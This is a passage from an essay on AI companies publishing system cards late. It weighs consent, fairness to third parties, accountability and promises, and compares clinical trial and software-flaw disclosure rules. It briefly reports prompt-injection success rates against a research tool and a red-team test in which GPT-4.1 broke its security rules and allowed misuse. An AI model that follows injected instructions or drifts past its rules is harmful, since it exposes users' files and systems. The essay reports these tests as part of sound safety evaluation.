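The Fable 5 figure includes two Fortune articles, the Wired report that Willison linked to, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. All these figures are minimums, and a systematic search could change them considerably, especially for Gemini.

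The pattern is consistent with delay reducing attention, but four cards are too few to establish that it does. Both cards published at launch came from Anthropic, which writes long cards and includes odd or embarrassing findings. The late ones were six or seven pages long. A seven-page card that didn't report a finding like blackmail might have had little coverage even if it had been published at launch. A better test would compare many cards of similar length from the same developers and count the articles about each card and its readers in the weeks after it appeared.

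### When delay attracts attention

A missing card can become news. Fortune published at least three articles about the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro: one while the card was missing, one when it was released, and one in August about the UK lawmakers' letter. Probably few cards of that length published at launch have had as much coverage in one magazine. Grok 4's missing card also got an article.

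Coverage of a missing card puts pressure on companies and warns readers that they lack information, but it can't report what the card will contain. People who read that Grok 4 had no card learned that xAI might have something to disclose, but they would have had to notice the later card to find out about the virology scores. The earlier coverage may even make editors less interested in the card when it is published, because the story seems old.

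### When a punctual card hides a finding

Publishing on launch day doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a particular result. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden limits on about the thirteenth page of the card and left them out of the executive summary. Axios's launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), listed the topics that the model would hand to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), but not AI development. A reader who relied on the summary or that list would have missed the limits.

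The same card has a biology result that may matter more. Six small teams spent 16 hours using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without plant disease specialists did better than all three teams that had them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Anthropic called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be approaching the CB-2 weapons threshold, but left it out of the executive summary. Mowshowitz drew attention to it, while Fortune's two articles on the backlash covered only the hidden limits.

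An error in the summary also lasted longer than the secrecy. Anthropic had described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the full assessment. It corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after the launch.

We only know about the findings in long cards that some reader noticed, so known cases make these cards look easier to search than they are. A short late card with a clear summary could inform more people than a 300-page card published at launch. A card probably has the best chance of being noticed if it comes out at launch and puts its most important findings on the first page.

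### Low attention does not prove intent

A company might publish bad news late to avoid scrutiny, but low attention is not evidence that it did so for that reason. In *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, an earlier version of their study, DellaVigna and Pollet found that Friday earnings announcements were 45% more likely to contain a negative surprise, and they took this as a sign of strategic timing. But a pattern across thousands of announcements can't show why one company chose a particular Friday.

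Only five system cards have a measured gap between release and publication, too few to test whether late cards contain worse news than punctual ones. Meta's late report for Muse Spark did include a less reassuring risk assessment than its launch post, but a full report normally includes more bad news than an announcement does.

The release of Google's card on the same day as OpenAI's launch is equally weak evidence of intent. Google may have chosen that day because reporters would be busy, or it may have published the card when staff finished it. Internal messages about the timing would help settle the question, as would evidence that a company repeatedly published its worst results on busy days. Without such evidence, critics can fairly say that a delay reduced scrutiny, but not that the company intended it to.

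## Why might risk information have to come before use?

People can lose something when a card is late even if the company hasn't wronged them. Showing that a company must publish by a certain date, and not just that doing so would help, requires saying what the company owes and to whom. There are four arguments for such a duty, based on users' consent, fairness to third parties, the quality of the company's own reasoning, and the promises it has made. They don't all support the same deadline, because "publish before use" can mean three things.

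### Three demands

- **Advance publication:** the company publishes the card some time before release, so that outsiders can object while it can still change its plans.
- **Same-day publication:** the card is public by the time the model is.
- **Private disclosure:** the company gives a regulator its risk assessment before release, whether or not it publishes anything.

California requires companies to publish no later than launch day. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to private disclosure. None of the American state laws gives the public time to comment before a launch. OpenAI voluntarily came close to doing so for one type of risk when it described GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities in advance.

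Private disclosure has critics too. In 2025 Transformer reported that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, opposed making developers share adversarial testing results with the government, saying this could "inadvertently create significant security risks". Anyone who stole a list of attacks that work on a model could use them.

### Consent

The consent argument is about people who use the model.

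1. Using a model exposes a person to risks, such as bad medical advice.
2. A person accepts a risk only if they had a chance to learn about it in time to refuse.
3. The company knows about some risks that users can't easily discover, and a late card keeps early users from learning about them.

People who use a model before its system card is published have not accepted the risks the card later discloses, so the company can't excuse any harm by pointing out that they chose to use the model.

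Medicine has the best-developed rule of this kind. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Informed Consent*, US courts first recognised in 1914 that patients must consent to treatment, but did not add until 1957 that doctors must give patients the information relevant to their decision. Under the modern rule, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a competent adult is normally impermissible without that person's informed and voluntary consent, even if doctors recommend it and it would help the patient. To obtain informed consent to an operation, a doctor must explain the risks beforehand.

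The obvious objection is that few users read system cards, so not having one at launch would affect few users' decisions.

One reply is that what often matters is whether people had the opportunity to choose well, not how well they chose, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Bromwich and Millum (2013) similarly argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. Suppose one doctor explains a risk to a patient who isn't listening, and another doctor says nothing. Both patients remain ignorant of the risk, but only the second doctor has failed in a duty. A user who ignores a published card is like the first patient, and a user with no card to read is like the second.

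Companies that rely on this reply, though, have to give users a real opportunity to understand the risks. A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again, and a hospital can't obtain informed consent just by handing a patient a 300-page file. On this argument, companies should also put a short account of the main risks where users will see it.

Differences between using a chatbot and having an operation also weaken the argument. Medical consent rules protect people from serious intrusions on their bodies, not trivial ones, and most chatbot conversations are trivial by that standard. Unlike a patient in surgery, a user can also stop after any message. The comparison is closer for someone who relies on a model for advice about medication, or for a business that lets a model act inside its computer systems.

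Publishing the card on the day of release is enough for most users, because anyone who wants to read it first can wait to use the model. It may not be enough for people who don't choose when they start using the model. Meta planned to add Muse Spark to WhatsApp and Instagram within weeks of its launch, and people who already used those apps would have needed the information before the change. Disclosing the risks privately doesn't help users consent, because they don't see the information.

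### Prospectuses

Financial law applies a similar idea to buyers. A prospectus describes an investment and its risks to people who might buy it. In the United States, the seller registers the securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the registration takes effect later. The SEC's *The Dissemination of ’33 Act Prospectuses* (1969) explains that sellers usually offer securities before the registration takes effect and sell them afterward. Investors can therefore study a preliminary prospectus before they can buy. The law also forbids delivering a security unless a final prospectus accompanies or precedes it.

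The SEC (2005) also adopted a rule that a court deciding whether a seller misled a buyer must ignore anything the buyer learned only after committing to buy. The seller need not have disclosed every important fact by then, but it can't have left out facts needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. The SEC called the principle of judging sellers by what buyers knew at the time of sale "unassailable".

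Under this rule, Meta's launch-day claim that Muse Spark fell "within safe margins" would be judged without considering the later report, which rated the model as likely "high risk" before safeguards. Meta could answer that it misled nobody because its claim was about the model with safeguards. But it could not defend the claim by saying that the details came out later.

The SEC acknowledges that buyers generally commit themselves before the prospectus rule requires sellers to deliver the final prospectus. Since 2005, most sellers have also been able to meet that requirement by filing the final prospectus with the SEC, where anyone can look it up. The SEC declined to extend this option to preliminary prospectuses in initial offerings because it wanted potential investors to receive them. A company that published an accurate risk summary at launch and a full card later would therefore be closer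 to securities practice than one might expect.

A prospectus and a system card also protect different people. A prospectus is meant to protect the buyer's money, and a misled buyer can sue. Many of the most serious findings in a system card concern harm to people who haven't bought the system.

### Product warnings

Product law is a closer match in that it is about safety. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, recognises three kinds of product defect: faulty manufacturing, faulty design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. It assesses them as of the time of sale. Under its definition, as quoted by the legal review site Jotwell, a product has a warning defect if a reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

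Courts have also had to deal with people ignoring warnings. Jacobson (2022) explains in *Are My Warnings Enough?* that in some states, once a plaintiff shows that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate one. This "heeding presumption" makes it harder for a company to escape responsibility by arguing that nobody reads the label.

However, most of a system card is not a warning in this sense. Telling a user that Grok 4 scored 71% on a virology test does not help them use it more safely. Microsoft's notice that the model was "not a deploy and forget model", with its advice to add further checks, is much more like a product warning. More text can also make a warning worse. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that warnings cost so little that omitting one can easily look negligent, but that too many may desensitise or confuse people.

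The comparison therefore supports having a few usable warnings ready on the first day, but it gives much less support to a deadline for the other 290 pages.

### Fairness to people who never agreed

People who don't use a model can't refuse its risks, so the third-party argument has to rest on their being owed reasons for those risks rather than on their consent.

1. A powerful model can harm people who never use it, for example by making cyberattacks easier.
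2. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without sufficient reasons.
3. The people at risk, or someone acting for them, must be able to examine those reasons before the company acts.

If all three premises are true, the company has to disclose its reasons before release.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder defends something close to the second premise. He also holds that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of risk shows why any such theory needs limits. If everyone at risk had to agree, any resident could stop everyone else from driving in their town. One suggested solution is that a risk can be acceptable as part of a fair exchange, as when each driver puts others at risk and accepts a similar risk from them.

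That solution fits AI less well. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, but considered other groups most vulnerable. A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack has imposed no comparable risk on an AI company, although the patient may benefit from AI in other ways.

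The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a company can have good reasons for a release without showing them to anyone. Careful drivers don't publish a justification for each journey either. But drivers follow public rules and need a licence, while AI companies largely set their own danger thresholds and judge their own results. The survey also describes competitive pressure on developers to take fewer precautions. Outsiders therefore have grounds for wanting to see a company's reasons.

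#### No time to object

Same-day publication gives third parties no time to examine the system card or the model before the risk begins. This is a sound objection to the claim that same-day publication gives third parties a say in the release.

Fairness to third parties is a weaker reason to publish before release when a company runs the model on its own servers, because most of the exposure comes after the first day and the company can still restrict the model. Anthropic, for example, agreed to change Fable 5's hidden limits a day after launch, once critics had read about them. The reason is strongest for models whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

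The argument doesn't include a specific notice period, but the GPT-6.2 release gives a rough idea of how long people need. Mowshowitz published his detailed review of the system card four days after it came out. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access to the models. A week's notice would let specialists read a card properly, but it would rarely be enough time for new tests.

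Alternatively, a regulator could examine the reasons on the public's behalf. That would suit details that are too dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar division for audits, with summaries for outsiders and full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. But private disclosure does little for third parties unless the regulator understands the material and can act on it.

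*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. California's legislature went further in this direction when it passed SB 1047, which was vetoed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments and created a dedicated regulatory board, while SB 53 does neither.

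### Making the company finish its reasoning

The checking argument is about the release decision itself.

1. People reason more carefully if they set out their reasons before committing themselves and expect to have to defend them.
2. A company that must publish at launch has to set out its reasons by then.
3. A company that writes its card afterwards has already committed itself, so its staff are more likely to defend the decision than to question it.

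If this is right, a launch-day deadline could improve decisions even if hardly anyone reads the card, as long as staff expect someone competent to read it.

The best evidence is a psychology experiment with 325 people, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). Participants were asked about four political issues, including the death penalty and a nuclear weapons freeze. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and others thought their answers were anonymous. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half wrote them down afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue a person considered and how well they connected them.

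| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |

Expecting to justify their views made people reason in more complex ways if they had not yet committed to a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to defend their views, so those who committed first are a fair model for a company that always intended to publish a system card but wrote it after launch.

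The experiment differs greatly from a release decision, since its participants were individuals giving political opinions. Complex reasoning is also not always correct. Even with the deadline, a company could approve a release on Monday and write the card in time for a launch on Friday, so that it recorded its reasons before the release but after the decision.

#### The flattering card

A more damaging objection is that a company can publish a flattering card on time, and the same experiment offers some support for this. Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that their listener was liberal and others that the listener was conservative. When they thought before stating a position, those expecting a liberal averaged about 5.5 on a seven-point scale of liberal opinion, and those expecting a conservative about 4.4. People with no audience averaged 4.8.

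*Do the Right Thing* describes a similar result in a more realistic setting, a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than what was most accurate. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The useful kind, he said, requires an audience that people respect and whose views they don't know, and no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. A company's investors and customers are a poor match for that audience, because staff know what those readers would like to read.

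Even a flattering system card is more useful at launch than a month later, because it records the company's claims before anyone knows how the release will turn out. In its late card for Grok 4, for example, xAI could describe the model after repairs. If a company publishes a card at launch and later changes its account, critics can compare the two versions.

A company that lies also takes a legal risk in California. The State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 refers to a ban on false or misleading statements, though lawmakers exempted statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

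Publishing risk information before use only helps with claims that someone can check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies report. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that independent experts need access to information that companies don't publish.

SecureBio had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its private findings led OpenAI to correct the model before launch. A card published on launch day would have come too late to prompt that correction. The case for disclosure as a check is therefore strongest when the information reaches someone competent to criticise it before the release decision. That could be a regulator, although a company that knows a regulator's preferences may simply write to please it. Advance publication would reach a less predictable audience.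 Same-day publication helps mainly because staff know beforehand that the card will be published.

### Promises

A company that said it would publish a system card may owe people one even if the other arguments fail. A promise gives its recipient a claim on whoever made it. If publishing late breaks the promises that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made to governments, it wrongs someone even if nobody is harmed.

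The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that someone who receives a promise gains temporary authority over what the promiser does in that matter. It also describes David Owens's view that people value this authority for its own sake, not only because it helps them predict what others will do. On either view, a company can't show that it kept its promise by showing that publishing the system card late did no damage.

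Philosophers disagree about whether a warning would be enough. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain that Scanlon's principle about promises requires people to do what they said they would do, and that warning the other person it won't happen does not satisfy the principle. Other philosophers think a promise creates only a duty to prevent harm to people who rely on it, so a timely warning would be enough. Google would struggle to meet even this weaker standard for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it called the card "forthcoming" only after people had started using the model.

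Companies have a good answer to all this, which is that their promises had no deadline and were made to governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a promise is owed only to the person who received it. A government could therefore excuse a late card, and users would have no separate complaint. The reply that governments sought the promises for the public's benefit, and that companies were happy for the public to hear about them, is only partly convincing. If a neighbour promises a mother to drive her son home, the son benefits, but the mother can release the neighbour from the promise.

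The argument is much stronger when a company publicly promises a date. If OpenAI had promised the public the GPT-6 Astra card on launch day and then published it three weeks late, it would clearly have broken that promise.

Even so, a company can avoid this argument by promising nothing. A rule based only on promises would favour the companies that promise least, so promises alone can't justify a deadline for everyone.

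### Which argument supports which demand?

| Argument | Advance publication | Same-day publication | Private disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed if users can't choose when to start | Enough for most users | No support |
| Third parties | Strong support, especially for downloadable models | Weak support, because objections come after release | Good support if the regulator can act |
| Checking | Good support if it comes before the decision | Some support | Good support if the regulator is competent |
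| Promises | Only if the company promised it | The most natural reading of a promise to report on public releases | Only if the company promised it |

Companies and their critics can be arguing about different obligations, one to customers and the other to third parties. A company that has shown its test results to a government institute may have done something for third parties while telling its customers nothing. Publishing a thorough card at launch treats customers fairly, but it gives everyone else no chance to object before release.

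Advance publication comes closest to satisfying all four arguments, except where the details are too dangerous to publish. Private disclosure followed by a public card on launch day would come almost as close if the regulator had the power to delay the release.

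## What reasons are there for publishing later?

Google has publicly defended a missing card by saying that the model was only a preview, and OpenAI by saying that its model was not at the frontier. A company could also argue that it had finished the tests but not the writing, that a later card would be more accurate, that competitors would not wait, or that some findings would help attackers. No company with a late card appears to have made any of these four arguments its main public defence, but each has some merit.

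### The model is only a preview

Before settling on a final version of a model, a company may release an early one to see how it behaves with real people, collect complaints and replace it a few weeks later. Fully documenting every version would take staff away from improving the model, and the documents would soon be out of date.

TIME reports that Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. Google's aim with such releases was to give limited access, improve the model using people's feedback, and publish a card when the model was ready for production. Kahn and Nolan reported that Google also planned to publish its most detailed report only "once per model family".

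But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already widely available. Days before Doshi's interview, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the UK lawmakers who later complained, compared this to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes don't work.

The test results for the March preview were also still useful after Google replaced it. When Google updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests. For the other dangers, it relied on the March results to conclude that the new version was unlikely to reach a critical level.

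#### What should decide when a card is due?

Labels such as "Preview" and "Experimental" are unreliable because a company can change them without changing the model. In its April card, Google called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the May card, it renamed the same model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the word "Preview" to its successor.

The number of users is a better guide, since a model with more users will give more people bad answers. But a single user can carry out a cyberattack, so it also matters who the users are and whether the company knows who they are.

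Google handled its next big launch differently. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a group of trusted cybersecurity partners and planned more testing before it widened access. Google opened the model to the public on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and published a post on the model's safety the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

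A company can reasonably hold back a public card during a preview like that one, because it knows who has the model, can explain the risks to them directly, and can withdraw access. It loses most of that control once anyone can sign up, so open access is the best sign that a card is due. The model's abilities matter more for how much the card should cover than for when it should be published.

### The model is not at the frontier

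OpenAI didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the company had more capable models. When CyberScoop asked for more detail for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI pointed to its safety framework, which focuses on releases that might plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards reports don't address. It also pointed to a 2023 statement that it would prioritize testing models "more powerful than the current industry frontier".

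Concentrating tests on the most capable models is a reasonable way to use scarce testing staff. If a company has tested a stronger model and found the risk acceptable, a weaker one is less likely to introduce a new catastrophic risk. GPT-4.1 was well behind o3, which got a card the same week, so someone looking for help with a weapon would probably have chosen o3. The comparison table in Google's May card lists GPT-4.1 at 66.3% and o3 at 83.3% on a test of advanced science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% and o3 scored 20.3%.

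However, a less capable model is not always better behaved. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's advice on writing instructions did not fix this. SplxAI got better results by rewriting the instructions from scratch, which took its staff four to five hours.

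SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding faults, and it had originally written its instructions for GPT-4o, so the test partly measured compatibility. But many businesses were about to switch to GPT-4.1 with their old instructions. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected wide adoption because OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI said in its launch post that paid graders had preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

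A model with modest abilities can also reach many people. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI later made GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, the default for all ChatGPT users, including free users. Around then, OpenAI posted some GPT-4.1 results on its new Safety Evaluations Hub web page. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, they included a score of 0.40 on a test of short factual questions. Although a few scores are not a system card, OpenAI could evidently publish some results without writing a long report.

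If a model changes little, its card can be short, which makes it easier to finish by launch day. In the *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, OpenAI explained that its approach to safety for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as in two earlier cards and referred readers to them. A similar note for GPT-4.1 could have named the tests OpenAI was relying on and let outsiders judge whether they still applied.

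Small version numbers can be misleading, too. Muse Spark 1.1 sounds like a minor update, but Meta found that it reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards. If Meta had skipped the report because of the version number, the public would not have known this.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether to test every adjusted version of a model, but objected that OpenAI had not been clear about dropping its earlier commitment to do so. A company that decides a model needs no card can at least say so on launch day and explain why.

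### The tests were finished, but not the writing

Tests and safeguards protect people more than the system card does. If a company has done that work properly, it seems wasteful to keep a useful product from customers while staff format tables and check footnotes.

Deep research is the best example for this argument, because OpenAI says it completed safety tests and governance reviews before the first customers had access. But this also means that a launch-day summary would have required little extra work. OpenAI's policy required an internal group to settle the tool's four risk ratings before release. If OpenAI followed that policy, it had all four ratings before 2 February and could have published them in a single sentence.

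OpenAI could also have warned customers about prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions that the model may follow. In tests with images, these attacks worked between 5% and 19% of the time before OpenAI added protections. Afterwards, four of the five kinds of attack always failed and the fifth worked 2.6% of the time. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests. A customer about to let the tool read both private files and unfamiliar websites could have used that warning straight away.

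Google and Meta were probably in a similar position. A Google council reviewed test data and made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so someone must have prepared material for the council. Meta describes its Muse Spark report as containing the evidence that informed the launch decision, so Meta must have had that evidence before launch.

Preparing internal material for publication takes some work. Lawyers may want to read it, and engineers have to check that the figures match the version on sale. This might take a few days for a company that has already argued the case internally, though no company appears to have published an estimate. Companies already do similar work for their marketing. Meta published benchmark scores comparing Muse Spark with its rivals when it launched the model (Fortune, 2026), and Google had benchmark results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first day.

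Croft told TIME that it came down to priorities, and asked how much of Google's huge investment went into public safety and reassurance compared with computing power. A late write-up is a reasonable excuse for delaying a 200-page document, but it doesn't explain why there was no one-page document.

### A later card can be more accurate

Test results often need checking. OpenAI found that one test overstated how often its deep research model made false claims about people, because some of the answer key was out of date. For example, the model might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. Someone had to look at individual answers to notice this, and a rushed card might have presented the raw score without comment.

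A card published later can also include evidence from actual use, which laboratory tests cannot supply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), a card for two updated models, includes a section on how the models perform in cases that users had flagged. Reuel and colleagues found that reports published after release tend to be fuller, though their evidence for this is weak.

However, checking has no natural end, so a company that waits until its methods stop improving will never publish. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late, yet the company soon replaced some of its figures. Google described its work on evaluations as "an ongoing process", which included refining the automated grader that decides whether an answer breaks the rules.

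Evidence from real use is an even weaker reason to wait, because it can't have informed the decision to release the model. If the first card includes it, readers may struggle to separate what the company knew at launch from what it learned from customers. Later evidence is more useful in an update or a separate document. For example, Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that took account of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, then used the revised assessment in its card for the next model on 1 September.

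One danger of publishing early is that a company may announce that a model is safe and later find that the test was faulty. People who relied on the announcement may have been better off with no verdict. A company can reduce this risk by marking a result as preliminary and saying what it has yet to check, which is also more honest than leaving customers to guess why there is no card.

### Competitors won't wait, and users benefit sooner

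A company that delays a release to finish its system card may lose customers to one that doesn't. The public may then be no safer, because those customers will be using the other company's model, which may have weaker safeguards. People who would have benefited from the delayed model also have to wait.

OpenAI made the second part of this argument in June 2026, although it was discussing limited access rather than a late card. At the US government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, businesses and cyber defenders. Delay can do harm, because a security team that gets a better model two weeks earlier may fix a serious flaw before anyone exploits it.

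Companies also face competitive pressure. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be faster, first and dominant had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to account for competition. According to Kahn and Nolan, the company said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

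That exception shows why competition is a poor basis for a general rule that lets each company choose when to publish. If every company may lower its standards once another has done so, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Competition is a better argument for a law that holds every company to the same deadline, because then none gains an advantage by skipping the card.

Spending a few days on a summary is also a small delay compared with those companies accept for other reasons, and it would rarely decide who wins a market. Mills notes that Gemini 4 came out nearly a year after Google's previous flagship generation, and that the major release promised for June 2026 apparently never appeared. OpenAI expected the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 to last a couple of weeks.

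A developer can publish a system card on time even in a week crowded with releases. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, the same week Anthropic published its long card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is large and has practice at this, so a small developer might struggle to do the same, but it could still manage a few pages.

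### Some findings would help attackers

A card can contain dangerous information. It might describe an attack that gets past the model's filters, or list the steps in making a pathogen that the model helps with most, and either would be useful to someone who wants to misuse the model. If the company needs three weeks to repair the filters, delaying the card until they are repaired could prevent harm.

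The companies' own promises allow them to withhold some information. The Seoul commitments let a company hold back information if publishing it would "increase risk" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Nolan and Kahn note that companies were still supposed to share the more detailed information with their home governments. In the White House commitments, the companies agreed to report publicly on dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible. Both exceptions limit what a company has to publish, but neither addresses when it should publish.

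Removing a dangerous detail usually works better than delaying the whole card. Most of a card is harmless to publish. For example, knowing that a model sometimes invents answers about medicine doesn't help an attacker. Some dangerous material, such as a pathogen recipe, would also be no safer to publish three weeks later. In its May card, Google reported that no current Gemini model could consistently or completely get someone through the "key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon, but did not describe those stages in the summary of results.

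Delay makes more sense when the company is about to fix a specific weakness. Even then, the company can publish everything else at launch and add the description of that weakness after the fix.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a delay for security reasons in a related case. They want companies to release a small, downloadable imitation of each frontier model for researchers to study. The small model would have to appear one to three months after the main one, so that the company could first check for dangerous behaviour and possible misuse. This delay applies to files that nobody can recall once they are public, and a system card as a whole rarely carries that kind of risk.

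### When do other fields accept delay?

Medicine and computer security both allow people to publish important safety information late. In each field, other rules limit the harm.

#### Clinical trials

Researchers publish the results of a drug trial after it ends, mainly because the results are incomplete until then. Early figures can be misleading, and they can spoil the trial if doctors or participants change their behaviour in response.

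In the United States, sponsors of most drug trials beyond the earliest phase must register them publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They normally have to post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though they can get more time if the drug is not yet approved. Leading medical journals ask for registration before the first participant enrols. Because the register shows that a trial took place and what it was supposed to measure, anyone can see when results are missing.

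Before a drug trial begins, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and researchers must tell participants about the known risks. In many large trials, an independent committee also reviews the data as they come in and can recommend stopping. Most importantly, a regulator examines the evidence before the company can sell the drug. Research often continues after approval, but it adds to a label that already lists the known risks.

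When a system card is published late, the public is already using the model. GPT-4o was released while outside testing was still under way. The closest medical equivalent would be a company that started selling a drug halfway through a trial and promised to write the label later.

#### Software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait before they publish the details. If they published at once, attackers could use the flaw before users had a way to protect themselves.

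Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known policies of this kind. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway. The limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days end.

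Delayed disclosure of software flaws is closer to the situation with AI models, because millions of people may be using the faulty software during the delay. But the delay gives the software's maker time to protect them. The maker also doesn't control the date, since the researcher who found the flaw can publish without its permission. With a late system card, the company that benefits from the delay usually decides how long it lasts.

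#### How late system cards compare

| Condition | Clinical trials | Software flaws | Late system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public knows that information is due | Yes, from the register | Sometimes | Sometimes: Google promised a card, xAI did not |
| Someone independent knows the facts during the wait | Ethics and monitoring committees, then a regulator | The researcher who found the flaw | Sometimes outside testers, who may need the company's permission to publish |
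| There is a fixed deadline | Usually a year after the main data are complete | Often 90 days | None in the known cases |
| Publishing early would itself cause harm | It can distort the trial | It can help attackers | Only for some details |

The late cards on record do badly on all four conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to meeting the first two, because Google called its card "forthcoming" and gave the model to outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, according to TIME. But Google promised the card only after reporters had asked, and the card it published in May mentioned outside testers without naming them.

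A company could meet most of these conditions without much difficulty. It could announce at launch when the card will come out, let an outside tester publish if the company misses that date, and delay only the details that would cause harm. The EU's Code of Practice already allows a short delay on similar terms, although the public doesn't see the interim report.

### A short card first, and the full one by a fixed date

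The obvious compromise is for the company to publish a few pages at launch and promise the full card by a named date. The short card would need to include:

- the version the company tested and when it finished testing
- the danger thresholds the model reached, both before and after safeguards
- the known failures most likely to hurt users, and what users can do about them
- the outside groups that tested the model, and whether they did so before release
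- any tests that the company has not finished or not yet written up
- the date of the full card

Publishing a short card at launch and a longer one later would deal with most of the reasons for delay. Staff would have time to write and check the long version, and the company could mark uncertain results as preliminary and leave out dangerous details. The company would lose at most a few days to its competitors. A short card could also meet California's launch-day requirement if it contained everything the law requires.

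Two companies have come fairly close. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about the right length, but it was late, lacked the most important results and gave no date for them. Meta did better with Muse Spark. It summarised its tests on launch day and described a new series of reports that would cover its risk assessments, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it was still working on. But it left the likely "high risk" rating for the full report, and a short card should include that sort of result.

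That omission shows the main weakness of the compromise, which is that a company could put the good news in the short card, when most people are paying attention, and save the bad news for the long one. A fixed list of contents would make this harder, particularly if it required the threshold results from before safeguards were applied, but a company could still describe those results in a flattering way.

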